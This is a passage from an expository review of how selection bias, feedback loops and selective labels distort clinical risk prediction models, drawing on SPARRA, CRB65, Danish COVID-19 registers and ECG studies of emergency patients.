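Scotland's SPARRA score predicts emergency hospital admission within a year, and family doctors can see it for their patients. The third version came into use in 2012/13. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, trained the fourth version on records from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already act on the third. They warn that if a risk factor led doctors to give extra care, it may no longer seem to raise the risk in the new data. Patients with that factor could then lose the extra care.

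Their solution is to give doctors the higher of the two scores. This slightly worsened the AUC and calibration in their tests, but the old score may already have improved the outcomes used in those tests, so the true decline could be smaller. Where the two scores differed by more than 10 percentage points, the new one was better calibrated. It may be the better model, but we would expect the same result if doctors had acted on the old score's high predictions and prevented some admissions.

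Nobody can measure how much use of the old score lowered the apparent risk, because it was available throughout Scotland, leaving no comparable group without it. The average effect is probably modest. Liley and colleagues assume, for another calculation, that 20% of emergency admissions are avoidable. If doctors prevented all of those, a true risk of 50% would appear as 40%.

Errors could be larger in intensive care, and in both directions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. They don't get ECMO and they die, so the retrained model predicts a 0% chance.

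The hospital could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the model's accuracy in such cases. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can keep ranking patients well while its use harms them, and that a fall in the AUC after deployment can be a sign that it is helping them.

Vaid and colleagues found that no updating method worked in every setting, and suggested that hospitals may have to record when a model was used. Such records would show which patients were affected, but not what would have happened to them without the alert. Withholding some alerts at random, as Corbin and colleagues proposed for laboratory tests, would show this, but it is much harder to justify when the alert warns that a patient may die.

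### Which exclusions are justified?

Some exclusions are right, because a model doesn't need to learn from patients it won't be used for. Haghighathoseini excluded everyone under 18, reasoning that COVID-19 differs in children. A cut-off of 21 would have been equally defensible, but the choice doesn't matter as long as hospitals apply the same limit when they use the model. Including other kinds of patients can even make a model slightly worse. In the N3C data, models trained only on patients with an exact admission time performed slightly better on such patients than models trained on everyone, despite having less than half as many records.

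Whether an exclusion is justified depends on how the model will be used. It is justified if staff could apply the same rule with only the information they have at the time of prediction, and would not use the model for patients the rule excludes. It is harmful if some excluded patients will receive a prediction and their risk differs from that of included patients with the same predictors.

| Patients left out of the data | Justified for a model used | Harmful for a model used |
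|---|---|---|
| Those who die or go home within 48 hours | after two days in hospital | on arrival |
| Those sent straight to intensive care | on the general ward | in the emergency department, to decide who needs intensive care |
| Those whom surgeons turned down | to inform people already accepted for surgery | to decide whom to accept |
| Those who arrive with a do-not-resuscitate order | only for patients without such an order | for everyone who arrives |

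Doctors often write a do-not-resuscitate order during a hospital stay, for example on the fifth day, when a patient is getting worse. Nobody can know on arrival who will later receive such an order, so a model built without these patients will still have to assess others like them if it is used on arrival. The same is true of patients who later transfer to another hospital or who are still in hospital when data collection ends.

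Liley and colleagues handled deaths correctly when deciding whom to exclude. They excluded people who had died before the prediction date, since no doctor would need a score for them. They kept those who died during the following year and counted the death as a bad outcome, even without an emergency admission. They argue that excluding these people would have removed the most critically ill. There were 57,183 such records, about 5% of all bad outcomes.

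The rule excluding patients with no recorded admission time is harder to judge. A hospital that never records the time can't run a model that needs an exact 48-hour window, so excluding its patients would be justified. But if a hospital does record the time and it is missing only from the research copy, the hospital could run the model on patients like those the rule removed. A justified exclusion can also become harmful later, for example if a hospital starts using a ward model in its emergency department.

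## How do models built on hospitalized patients fare outside the hospital?

Few studies have followed both patients who were hospitalized and those who stayed at home. Some of the best evidence comes from pneumonia scores, because researchers derived them from hospital patients and NICE recommends that family doctors use one of them, CRB65. Studies of COVID-19 provide more evidence, especially in Denmark, where researchers could link tests, hospital stays and deaths for nearly all adults over 30.

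### CRB65 in general practice

Among the hospital patients used to develop CRB65, 1.2% of those with no points died within 30 days, compared with 8.2% of those with 1 or 2 points and 31.3% of those with 3 or 4. Family doctors see much milder illness. In *Suspected community-acquired pneumonia in an ambulatory setting (CAPA)*, Partouche, Buffel du Vaure and colleagues (2015) followed 886 adults whom French family doctors suspected of having pneumonia. Within about six weeks, 62 of them (7%) were hospitalized and three died.

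The doctors recorded every item of the score for 642 patients, of whom 399 had no points and 243 had at least one. At the hospital death rates, about five of the 399 and about 20 of the 243 would have died. The score thus predicts about 25 deaths among the 642 patients, but at most three died.

This comparison somewhat overstates the score's error. Most of the French patients with any points had only one, whereas 8.2% is an average for hospital patients with one or two. Some of the French patients probably didn't have pneumonia, since 17% had a negative X-ray and 19% had no X-ray. Partouche and colleagues also suggest that some people with severe disease may have gone straight to an emergency department. That would help explain the low death rate, but the score would still overestimate risk for the patients who come to a family doctor.

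Treatment can't explain the gap. Hospital care presumably saved some of the patients in the original data, which would make the score understate the risk at home. In France, the score overstated the risk, so the difference in how ill the patients were must have outweighed any effect of treatment.

### Why the reviews of CRB65 disagree

An early meta-analysis of 14 studies concluded that CRB65 predicted deaths well in hospital but overestimated them in the community. Among community patients with 1 or 2 points, it predicted nearly five times as many deaths as occurred. In 2019, Ebell, Walsh and colleagues updated this work in *Meta-analysis of Calibration, Discrimination, and Stratum-Specific Likelihood Ratios for the CRB-65 Score*. Across 29 studies, there were 1.04 deaths for each one predicted (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.19), which suggests almost perfect calibration on average.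 But about 97% of the patients came from two German studies of inpatients.

A third review, *Prognostic factors and prediction models for hospitalisation and all-cause mortality in adults* (Rijk, Platteel and colleagues, 2024), covered only primary care patients and found signs of the opposite error, underprediction. For CRB65, the ratio of observed to predicted outcomes ranged from 0.67 to 1.42 across four studies. The ratio was 1.46 for the Pneumonia Severity Index, the 1997 prediction rule, and 1.92 for CURB65.

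The reviews' results differ largely because their definitions of a community patient differ. The early meta-analysis compared people treated in the community with people treated in hospital. The high ratios for the Pneumonia Severity Index and CURB65 come from a single cohort of 590 people aged 65 or over, drawn from the general population. All had pneumonia confirmed by X-ray, and about 87% were treated in hospital. CURB65 predicted about 42 deaths, but 80 people died. This cohort provides little evidence about the patients whom a family doctor might safely leave at home.

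Studies of everyone who seeks care, admitted or not, are the most useful for deciding whom to admit. Ebell and colleagues found eight such studies with a low risk of bias, covering 17,248 patients. In these, 88 patients died for every 100 deaths that CRB65 predicted (confidence interval 69 to 113). CRB65 may therefore slightly overstate the average risk in this group, but the error is far smaller than in the French study.

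Looking only at people treated at home exaggerates the error, because doctors have already judged them well enough to stay there. In the six studies for which Ebell and colleagues list both figures, 0.2% to 4.4% of patients treated at home died, compared with 5.2% to 16.2% of those in hospital. As with the PORT patients, this difference reflects the doctors' judgement as well as the score.

The eight studies are also an imperfect guide to general practice because they include emergency department patients, who tend to be sicker than people visiting a family doctor. Ebell and colleagues found no eligible studies from North or South America, where hospitals may admit different patients. They also excluded one study because nobody in it had died. A study without deaths can't be used to measure how well a score ranks patients, but it is still evidence that predicted risks were too high, so excluding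 it slightly biases the pooled result against finding an overestimate.

### The ranking holds up better than the predicted risk

CRB65 ranks patients by their risk of death about equally well in every setting. Ebell and colleagues found a pooled AUC of 0.74 across all studies, and 0.76 in the low-bias studies that included both inpatients and outpatients. Rijk and colleagues report AUCs from 0.72 to 0.79 for patients with pneumonia in primary care, though the studies were small, with 11 to 80 deaths each.

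A score that ranks patients correctly can be adapted to a setting with a different average risk. Ebell and colleagues calculated likelihood ratios, which show how much a score should change a patient's odds of death. For patients who could be treated in either setting, the ratios were 0.13 for no points, 1.3 for 1 or 2 points and 5.6 for 3 or 4 points. The calculation is:

odds of death given the score = average odds of death × likelihood ratio

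| CRB65 points | Risk if 4% of all patients die | Risk if 0.3% of all patients die |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| 1 or 2 | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| 3 or 4 | 18.9% | 1.7% |

Ebell and colleagues give the figures for an average risk of 4%. The last column applies the same ratios to the death rate in the French study. This calculation is valid only if selection changes everyone's odds by the same factor, which is doubtful for patients with the highest scores. Someone who is confused, breathing fast and has low blood pressure is in danger in any setting, so 1.7% is probably too low. General practice studies include very few such patients. The French study had only 16 patients who were confused and eight who had low blood pressure.

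For most patients in general practice, the likely harm from overstated risk is an unnecessary referral. Everyone aged 65 or over scores at least one point. According to Rijk and colleagues, the older NICE guideline advised family doctors to consider hospital admission for patients with one point or more. That would have covered 38% of the French patients with a complete score, although only 7% of all patients in the study went into hospital. NICE now suggests considering referral for patients with two points or more. For those with one point, doctors can choose among options including care from the family practice, a "virtual ward" that monitors people at home, and hospital.

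The hospital scores do badly at predicting outcomes other than death, which doctors also want to predict. In a study of adults with symptoms of a chest infection, Rijk and colleagues report that CRB65 had an AUC of only 0.53, barely better than guessing, for predicting either hospital admission or a return to the doctor with new or worse symptoms. The three other versions of the score and the part of the Pneumonia Severity Index tested in the same study did no better. Return visits depend on much besides the severity of an infection, so the poor results aren't necessarily due to the scores having been developed in hospital.

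Models built in primary care might do better, but there is little evidence. Rijk and colleagues found four such models, only one of which had been externally validated. It predicted hospital admission or death in older people with chest infections, with an AUC of 0.74. This is no better than CRB65's AUC for death, though the outcomes differ. The main benefit of training on primary care patients should be better calibration, but none of the reviewed studies had measured it properly. The ratios of observed to predicted outcomes are the reviewers' own rough calculations.

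### COVID-19 deaths in Denmark

Zhang, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of potential collider bias*, used national registers to follow 3.7 million Danes aged 30 or over from March 2020 to April 2021. COVID-19 tests were free for all residents. The researchers counted a death as due to COVID-19 if it came within 30 days of a first positive test. They could compare the whole population with those who tested positive and those admitted to hospital.

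| | All residents | Tested positive | In hospital with COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,721,810 | 138,742 | 11,270 |
| Deaths from COVID-19 | 2,557 | 2,549 | 1,869 |
| Risk of death | 0.07% | 1.8% | 16.6% |
| Average age | 56 | 52 | 68 |

Hospital patients were nine times as likely to die as everyone who tested positive. Among those who tested positive and stayed out of hospital, about 0.5% died. A model that predicted the hospital average for everyone with a positive test would therefore overestimate their average risk ninefold. A real model would do better because it would include age, and the hospital patients were 16 years older on average. The remaining error would depend on how well the other predictors captured severity.

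The hospital group also left out 688 (27%) of the 2,557 people who died. The risk outside hospital was low on average, but some people there were clearly in great danger. They may have included frail people whose doctors thought hospital care would not help them. A model trained only on inpatients would be built without data on how such people fared.

### Air pollution and the risk of death

Zhang and colleagues tested whether limiting a study to patients distorts the estimated link between air pollution and death. They used the hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time between people with more and less exposure. For each increase of 0.55 micrograms per cubic metre in fine particles, the hazard ratio was 1.23 among all residents, 1.08 among people who tested positive and 1.04 among hospital patients. The confidence intervals for the two smaller groups included 1, so a study of patients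 alone would have found no clear association.

The researchers attribute the decline to collider bias. Pollution may make infection and severe illness more likely, so patients hospitalized from areas with clean air may have more of the other risk factors, such as poor underlying health. That would make pollution look less harmful among patients than it is.

However, some of the decline would occur without any bias. The risk that a resident dies of COVID-19 is the risk of catching it multiplied by the risk of dying once infected. If a given increase in pollution raised the risk of a positive test by 14% and the risk of death after a positive test by 8%, the hazard ratio would be about 1.23 among all residents and 1.08 among the infected. The first figure would be correct for a health department estimating the harm from pollution, and the second for a doctor assessing someone who has just tested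 positive. The study can't show how much of the decline is due to bias and how much is due to measuring a different risk.

The researchers then used inverse probability weighting, with weights based on a national health survey, to try to recover the association in the whole population. For fine particles, weighting raised the hazard ratio from 1.08 to 1.19 among the infected and from 1.04 to 1.12 among hospital patients, which closed about three quarters and two fifths of the gap to the whole-population figure. For nitrogen dioxide, weighting raised the hazard ratio too far, from 1.04 to 1.39 among the infected and to 1.33 among hospital patients, compared with about 1.17 among all residents. Among the infected, the weighted estimate was further from the whole-population figure than the unweighted one. Zhang and colleagues call the method useful, but without data on the whole population,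 nobody would have known which estimates to trust.

### Ethnicity and deaths in South London

Selection can also make a group look safer than it is. *Revisiting ethnic discrepancies in COVID-19 hospitalized cohorts* (Learoyd, Nicholas and colleagues, 2023) studied 3,133 patients at two South London hospitals during the first two waves of the pandemic. In the first wave, Black patients appeared less likely to die in hospital than White patients, with a hazard ratio of 0.63 (confidence interval 0.39 to 1.00) after adjustment for age, sex, deprivation and medical history. Studies of whole communities, however, had found a higher risk of death among Black people in that wave.

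When the researchers used national data to account for each group's chance of being hospitalized, the hazard ratio rose from 0.63 to 1.06, so the apparent protection disappeared. But the new confidence interval (0.56 to 2.00) includes the original estimate, so the correction alone is weak evidence that the hospital data were misleading. The disagreement with the community studies is better evidence.

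The hospital data could have produced this result in two ways. If Black people were admitted with milder illness than White people, they would be less likely to die once there, as in the example of asthma and pneumonia. Alternatively, Black people may have been more likely to become severely ill in the first place. Comparing only people ill enough for hospital would then remove much of the difference between the groups, because it arose before admission. Learoyd and colleagues call this overadjustment. Overadjustment alone would usually shrink a difference rather than reverse it, so the apparent protection fits the first explanation better.

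Some findings from hospital data changed little after the correction, so it would be a mistake to dismiss them all. Asian patients had about twice the risk of death of White patients both before the correction (hazard ratio 1.94) and after it (2.06), in line with other local and national studies. For a combined outcome of intensive care or death within 30 days, the hospital data had shown no difference between people of mixed or other ethnicity and White people. After the correction, people of mixed or other ethnicity had 49% higher odds, although the confidence interval only just excluded no difference.

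### ACE inhibitors and a symptom app

Griffith and colleagues describe an association that changed direction within one study. Researchers used data from a British phone app, where people reported their symptoms, to test whether ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, make COVID-19 more likely. In an early version of the data, people taking the drugs had more than four times the odds of reporting symptoms that suggested infection. In a later, larger version, they had about twice the odds, after adjustment for age, sex, weight, diabetes and heart disease. Among users who had been tested, the drugs seemed slightly protective, though the result was also consistent with no effect.

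Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that each group of users was selected differently. People who take these drugs may worry more about their health and be keener to use the app, and people with symptoms may be more likely to remember to report. According to a calculation in the app study, such selection could account for the whole association. The direction of the bias is hard to predict, though, because people who are very ill may not be able to use a phone.

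The outcome also changed between these comparisons, from symptoms to a test result. ACE inhibitors often cause a dry cough, which could be mistaken for a symptom of COVID-19 but wouldn't make a test positive. The reversal therefore isn't clear evidence of selection bias, but it does show that a model's developers could have learned little from the direction of the association in any one of these samples.

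### Health records and biobanks

Selection bias extends well beyond hospitals because people enter health records by seeking care. Contact with health care can itself be a collider, as in Weiskopf and colleagues' example of gout and rheumatoid arthritis. Developers can worsen this bias by keeping only patients with complete records.

Suppose that 10% of people are frail, whether or not they have diabetes. Among people without diabetes, 10% of those who are frail and 1% of the rest die within a year. Diabetes doubles both risks, so the true overall risk is 3.8% with diabetes and 1.9% without it. Doctors order a full set of blood tests for 90% of people with diabetes as part of routine checks. Among people without diabetes, they order the tests for 80% of those who are frail but only 20% of the rest. If the developers keep only people with complete blood results, the recorded risk is 3.8% in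 both groups. Diabetes no longer seems to matter, because the data exclude most of the people without diabetes who aren't frail. A model trained on these data would predict the correct risk for people with diabetes and twice the true risk for everyone else.

By contrast, models trained on biobanks, which collect health data and samples from volunteers, are more likely to understate the average risk than to overstate it. This is because people who take part in research, as Griffith and colleagues note, are more educated, more health-conscious and less likely to smoke than the general population. The same concern applies to large recent models such as Delphi-2M (2025), which was trained on UK Biobank data to predict people's future diseases. Including smoking as a predictor lets a model adjust for the shortage of smokers, but volunteers who smoke may still be healthier than other smokers in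 ways that nobody recorded.

Using only part of a biobank introduces further selection. Griffith and colleagues examined 2,556 characteristics of UK Biobank participants and found that those tested for COVID-19 differed from the others in their genes, behaviour, heart health, body measurements and demographic background. Early in the pandemic, Britain mainly tested health workers and people ill enough for hospital. Suppose 5% of infected people were severely ill, both among health workers and in the rest of the population. If only health workers were tested regardless of severity, 5% of the infected health workers in the data would be severely ill, compared with nearly all of the other infected people. A model trained on these data would predict a much lower risk of severe disease for health workers, even though their actual risk was the same.

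### From distorted associations to wrong predictions

The studies of ethnicity, air pollution and ACE inhibitors measured associations, and none tested a risk model that doctors were using. A distorted association can change a patient's predicted risk a lot or very little.

The error for air pollution would hardly matter. For someone with a 2% risk of death, a hazard ratio of 1.23 raises the risk to about 2.5%, and a ratio of 1.04 raises it to about 2.1%. The error for ethnicity could matter more. If a model gives a White patient a 10% risk, an otherwise identical Black patient would have a predicted risk of 6.4% with a hazard ratio of 0.63, and 10.6% with a ratio of 1.06. Both errors are small compared with the ninefold difference in average risk between Danish hospital patients and everyone who tested positive.

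A model trained on inpatients will therefore usually overstate the risk for people at home, even in groups whose risk looks misleadingly low in the hospital data. If developers then correct the average predicted risk, they can push the predictions for those groups below the true risk, as in Example B. Checking calibration only across the whole population would not reveal this, so developers also need to check it within each group.

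Few studies have directly tested how accurate these models are outside hospital. *Predicting mortality with severity assessment tools in out-patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (Akram, Chalmers and Hill, 2011) searched three decades of research and found 13 studies that reported outcomes for outpatients by pneumonia severity score. Those scores use at most about 20 inputs, and researchers have studied them for longer than almost any other risk model. Newer models with hundreds of inputs are harder to test on people at home, because many of the inputs are laboratory results that family doctors don't routinely have.

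## What happens when only patients chosen for testing have a known outcome?

Many patients in the data have no known outcome because no doctor ordered the test that would reveal it. For example, only an invasive examination can confirm a blocked heart artery, and most people who come to an emergency department never have that examination. Developers either leave the untested patients out or count them as free of the disease, and both choices can distort predicted risk.

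*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, introduced this problem to machine learning, though medicine had long known a form of it as verification bias. In the paper's main example, bail, a court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only by releasing them. Because judges release the defendants they consider safe, the known outcomes come from people thought to be at low risk, rather than at high risk as in medical testing.

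The paper also proposed contraction, a way to compare a model with human judges that relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90% of defendants and a stricter one releases 80%. From the lenient judge's 90%, researchers remove the people the model rates riskiest until 80% of that judge's defendants remain. They can then compare how many of the model's 80% and the stricter judge's 80% failed to return to court. The comparison is fair only if both judges get similar cases, and it can't be used to test the model on defendants whom even the lenient judge detained.

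A model trained on selective labels estimates the chance of disease in someone whom a human already suspected of having it, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. Its users may think the estimate applies more broadly. The problem persists, and D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes its core difficulty as having to evaluate a new system with data from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

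### ECG models that ranked untested patients backwards

Schubert and colleagues showed how serious this problem can be, using electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, from an American emergency department. In 2,437 visits, doctors catheterized the patient, threading a thin tube into the heart's arteries to look for blockages. In another 65,854 visits, with 102,925 ECGs, the patient had neither catheterization nor a stress test within ten days.

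The researchers took three large models that others had trained on ECGs and adapted them to predict which catheterized patients would have an artery opened or bypassed within ten days. About a third of these patients did. Nobody knows which untested patients had blockages, so for them the researchers counted major cardiac events and deaths within 30 days. The table gives the AUCs.

| Model | Artery procedure, catheterized patients | Cardiac event, untested patients | Death, untested patients |
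|---|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 0.770 | 0.478 | 0.442 |
| ECGFounder | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.396 |
| ECGFlow | 0.740 | 0.381 | 0.387 |

All three models were useful among catheterized patients but did worse than guessing among untested ones. ECGFlow ranked an untested patient who went on to have a cardiac event below one who didn't about 62% of the time. All the confidence intervals for untested patients lie below 0.5, the score expected from guessing, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom else to catheterize would tend to choose lower-risk patients over higher-risk ones.

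### Why a normal ECG can look like a sign of disease

Schubert and colleagues' explanation is that doctors may catheterize a patient because of an abnormal ECG alone, but they catheterize a patient with a normal ECG only if something else, such as symptoms or a blood test, is alarming. Some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG. Unstable angina, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood but isn't detectably damaged, can occur with a normal tracing. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually likely to have disease that the ECG can't show, and a model that receives only their ECGs learns to predict high risk from a normal one.

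Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal ECG and 1,000 have an abnormal one. In each group, 100 have hidden disease, which causes alarming symptoms but can't be seen on an ECG. Disease that an ECG can show affects 20 of the patients with a normal ECG and 200 of those with an abnormal one. Doctors test 90% of the patients with hidden disease and 90% of the other patients with an abnormal ECG, but only 5% of the other patients with a normal one.

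| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True risk of disease | 12% | 30% |
| Tested patients | 135 | 900 |
| Tested patients with disease | 91 | 270 |
| Risk among tested patients | 67% | 30% |
| Untested patients | 865 | 100 |
| Untested patients with disease | 29 | 30 |
| Risk among untested patients | 3.4% | 30% |

A model trained on the tested patients would correctly learn that a normal ECG carries more than twice the risk of an abnormal one in that group, but among the untested patients it carries about a ninth of the risk of an abnormal one.

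The selection formula explains the 67%. For a normal ECG, the selection ratio for hidden disease is 0.9 divided by 0.05, or 18. This raises the odds of hidden disease from 0.11 to 2, or a risk of 67%. For an abnormal ECG, the ratio is 1, so the risk stays at 10%.

The ranking reverses when the extra hidden disease among tested patients with normal ECGs outweighs the extra visible disease in patients with abnormal ones. If h is the risk of hidden disease among tested patients and v is the risk of visible disease, the condition is:

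h(normal) − h(abnormal) > v(abnormal) − v(normal)

In the example, the left side is 57 percentage points and the right side is 18. The condition is approximate because it is based on the assumption that tested and untested patients have the same risk of visible disease.

Schubert and colleagues then simulated the mechanism. They calculated the ideal predictions directly from known probabilities, so a small sample could not cause the errors. The risk of visible disease rose from 5% to 35% with the ECG signal, and hidden disease made up 70% of all cases. A warning sign that only the doctor could see was present in 90% of patients with hidden disease and 10% of the others. At a selection strength of 0, doctors tested half the patients at random. At the maximum strength of 1, they tested 90% of patients with the warning sign and between 5% and 90% of the rest, depending on the ECG.

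As selection grew stronger, the AUC among untested patients at first improved slightly, because fewer hidden cases remained in that group. It fell sharply once selection strength passed about 0.4, dropped below 0.5 at a strength near 0.6, and reached 0.38 at full strength. With full-strength selection, the AUC fell below 0.5 once hidden disease made up about 35% to 40% of cases. A model trained to predict only visible disease remained informative throughout. The AUC fell below 0.5 only when selective testing and hidden disease were both present.

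The simulated hospital was unusual, though. These settings imply that about 45% of its patients had the disease and that, at full strength, doctors tested 63% of them. In the American data, catheterized patients made up about 4% of the visits studied. The simulation shows that a reversal can happen, but it is a poor guide to how often one does.

### Some heart conditions carry over better than others

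If hidden disease causes the reversal, it should not occur in models trained on conditions that show clearly on an ECG. Schubert and colleagues tested this with ECGs from about 18,900 patients in Chongqing, China, who had all had an X-ray examination of their heart arteries. They trained a separate model for each of several conditions and applied each model to the American patients. STEMI is a heart attack with a characteristic ECG pattern, NSTEMI is a heart attack without that pattern, and a coronary occlusion is an artery that is completely or almost completely blocked. Acute coronary syndrome covers STEMI, NSTEMI and unstable angina. The table again gives AUCs.

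| Condition used for training | Same condition, Chongqing | Cardiac events, catheterized Americans | Cardiac events, untested Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary occlusion | 0.866 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| STEMI | 0.908 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| NSTEMI | 0.737 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.573 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.402 | 0.310 |

Among untested patients, the rate of cardiac events rose from 2.7% in the tenth with the lowest scores for coronary occlusion to 30.5% in the tenth with the highest. With scores for unstable angina, the rate fell from 34.3% in the lowest tenth to 5.7% in the highest. The model for any acute coronary syndrome seems to have learned both patterns, because events were common among patients with its lowest and highest scores and less common among those in between.

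This fits the theory well, but the unstable angina model's results have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve untested patients. In the Chongqing training data, 4,977 ECGs came from patients with unstable angina and 9,390 from patients without it, including about 2,100 from patients having a heart attack. A model trained to separate the two groups would correctly learn that signs of a heart attack count against unstable angina. It would therefore give low scores to people with damaged hearts wherever doctors used it. The results support this reading, since the model ranked events backwards even among catheterized Americans, with an AUC of 0.402. Reversing its ranking would give an AUC of 0.69 among the untested, almost as high as the STEMI model's.

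The three models in the first experiment have a related weakness. They learned to predict a procedure, but the researchers judged them on events and deaths. Some people with heart failure have very abnormal ECGs and a high risk of death, but no blocked artery to open. If the models learned to give such people low scores, they would rank patients' risk of death poorly in any group. Their AUCs for cardiac events among catheterized patients would help show whether this happened, but the paper reports only how well they predicted procedures in that group.

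The same outcome means different things in the two groups, as Schubert and colleagues acknowledge. Catheterized patients may receive treatment that prevents an event, while an event in an untested patient may result from a missed blockage or an unrelated cause. The untested group was very ill, with 4.6% dying within 30 days, and doctors may have considered some of them too frail for an invasive procedure.

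Comparing the last two columns of the table is the fairest test, because the model and the type of event stay the same. The AUC fell for unstable angina and for any acute coronary syndrome, and rose for the three conditions that are easier to see on an ECG. The theory predicts this pattern, although the changes are all less than 0.1. Selective testing therefore probably caused part of the reversal, and the change of outcome may have caused much of the rest. The danger for a hospital is the same in either case, because a respectable AUC among tested patients did not reveal the reversed ranking.

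### Which patients do doctors test for a heart attack?

Untested patients' later health can also show whether doctors were right not to test them. Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015 in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019), excluding patients aged 80 or over and those with a poor prognosis, such as people with dementia or advanced cancer. Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterization after 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients then had an artery opened or bypassed. A model with 16,405 predictors estimated the chance that a test would lead to such treatment.

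Over-testing was easy to measure because the test results of tested patients are known. In held-out data, testing led to treatment for 1% of tested patients in the lowest tenth of predicted risk, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Testing the lowest-risk fifth cost about $1.35 million per year of life gained, while testing the highest-risk fifth cost about $46,000. Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained, a common limit for good value.

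Under-testing was harder to establish. Doctors tested only 38% of patients in the highest-risk group, but they might have had good reasons not to test the others. The held-out data contained only 266 positive tests. If the predictions for untested high-risk patients were correct, testing them would have found 2,738 more people needing treatment, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered implausible. Doctors had seen patients' ECGs, but the original model did not include them. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added the ECGs, the predicted risk fell for every highest-risk untested patient who had one on file. The original model had overstated these patients' risk because doctors had used the ECGs to decide whom to test.

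Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore used the predictions only to sort untested patients into groups by risk, not to fill in the missing test results. They then counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of heart damage within 30 days. Among all eligible untested patients, 1.1% had such an event, below the 2% at which guidelines recommend considering a test. Among the 0.15% with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% did. The four highest-risk groups, which together made up 6.9% of the untested patients, all had rates above 2%.

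Doctors seem to have overlooked the danger to high-risk untested patients, rather than recognized it and thought the patients too frail for treatment. Doctors who recognized the danger would still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless, yet 4.3% of the high-risk untested patients who didn't get one had an event. The high-risk untested patients were also 58.5 years old on average, about the same age as the patients doctors tested.

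The paper's most direct evidence comes from differences between shifts. Some triage teams sent more patients for testing than others, and patients had little choice of team. On average, arriving during a high-testing shift made no significant difference to health. But among patients whose predicted risk was as high as the riskiest fifth of tested patients, one-year mortality was about 2.6 percentage points (34%) lower for those who arrived on the highest-testing shifts than for those who arrived on the lowest-testing ones.

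That effect looks too large to come from testing alone. In the widest gap the paper reports, 5.8% of these patients were tested on low-testing shifts and 32.3% on high-testing ones. Even with that gap, each additional test would have to lower the risk of death by about 10 percentage points to explain the effect, but the average risk in the group was less than 8%. The extra tests may have gone to unusually sick people, but it seems more likely that teams that tested more also gave better care in other ways, or that chance inflated the result. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that better care should also have helped low-risk patients, who did no better with those teams.

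The evidence for under-testing is still strong because it also includes events in untested patients, but the extent of under-testing is very uncertain. Depending on the assumptions, the number of untested patients who should have been tested was between 16% and nearly 100% of the number tested. The researchers again found both errors in a national sample of 4.4 million Medicare visits, though insurance claims contain much less information about each patient.

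Doctors' habits also determine which patients a model can learn from. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than others with the same predicted risk. Records of heart tests therefore contain too many people with chest pain and too few whose heart attacks cause only nausea or weakness.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model was trained on tested patients, but unlike the ECG models, it ranked untested patients in the right direction. It had the advantage of more of the information doctors had used, because its predictors included the main symptom and two years of medical history. It also had the advantage of predictions of adverse events learned from untested patients, which the researchers had added to its inputs. Selective labels don't always reverse a ranking, and the danger seems greatest when a model receives only one kind of information and doctors use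 many.

### When untested patients count as healthy

Leaving out the untested patients would have removed 97% of those emergency visits. Many developers avoid this by recording patients without a test as not having the disease. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, note that this is common in models of sepsis and hospital-acquired infections. It keeps everyone in the data, but wrongly records patients whose disease was missed as not having it.

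The error is larger for groups that doctors test less often. Suppose 10% of patients in each of two groups have an infection, and doctors test 80% of the infected patients in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded infection rates are 8% and 5%. A model that can tell the groups apart, even indirectly, will predict a lower risk for the second group. If doctors rely on that prediction, they will test the second group even less, and its recorded rate will fall further.

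Chang and colleagues distinguish disparate censorship, in which overall testing rates differ between groups, from undertesting, in which doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk. Disparate censorship may be appropriate if one group is healthier. Equal overall rates don't rule out undertesting, because a group with a higher risk should get more tests.

Undertesting can make a model rank patients better in one group than in another, but not if the groups have the same mix of predictors and the same risk for any given predictor values. In that case, the model may still understate risk, but it does so equally for both groups. If one group has more high-risk patients, undertesting that group widens the gap in ranking performance, while undertesting the lower-risk group has little effect because it hides fewer cases.

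In their simulations, the AUC was 0.98 in the lower-risk group and 0.99 in the higher-risk group when doctors missed nobody. With the most severe undertesting of the higher-risk group, the AUCs fell to 0.85 and 0.90. The drop was slightly larger in the lower-risk group, even though doctors had tested it fully, because one model served both groups and learned from the same false records. Real models would start from much lower AUCs, because the simulated disease was perfectly predictable from the data. The simulations measured only how well the model ranked patients by risk. Calibration probably suffers more often, since in the infection example the model understates both groups' risks even if it ranks patients perfectly within each group.

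Chang and colleagues then checked a widely used set of American hospital records, with 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients were significantly less likely to get seven of the nine tests examined. For example, doctors ordered a basic panel of blood chemistry in 63.7% of Black patients' admissions, compared with 71.3% of White patients'. They ordered blood cultures, which help identify sepsis, in 13.0% of admissions for Black patients and 15.2% for White patients.

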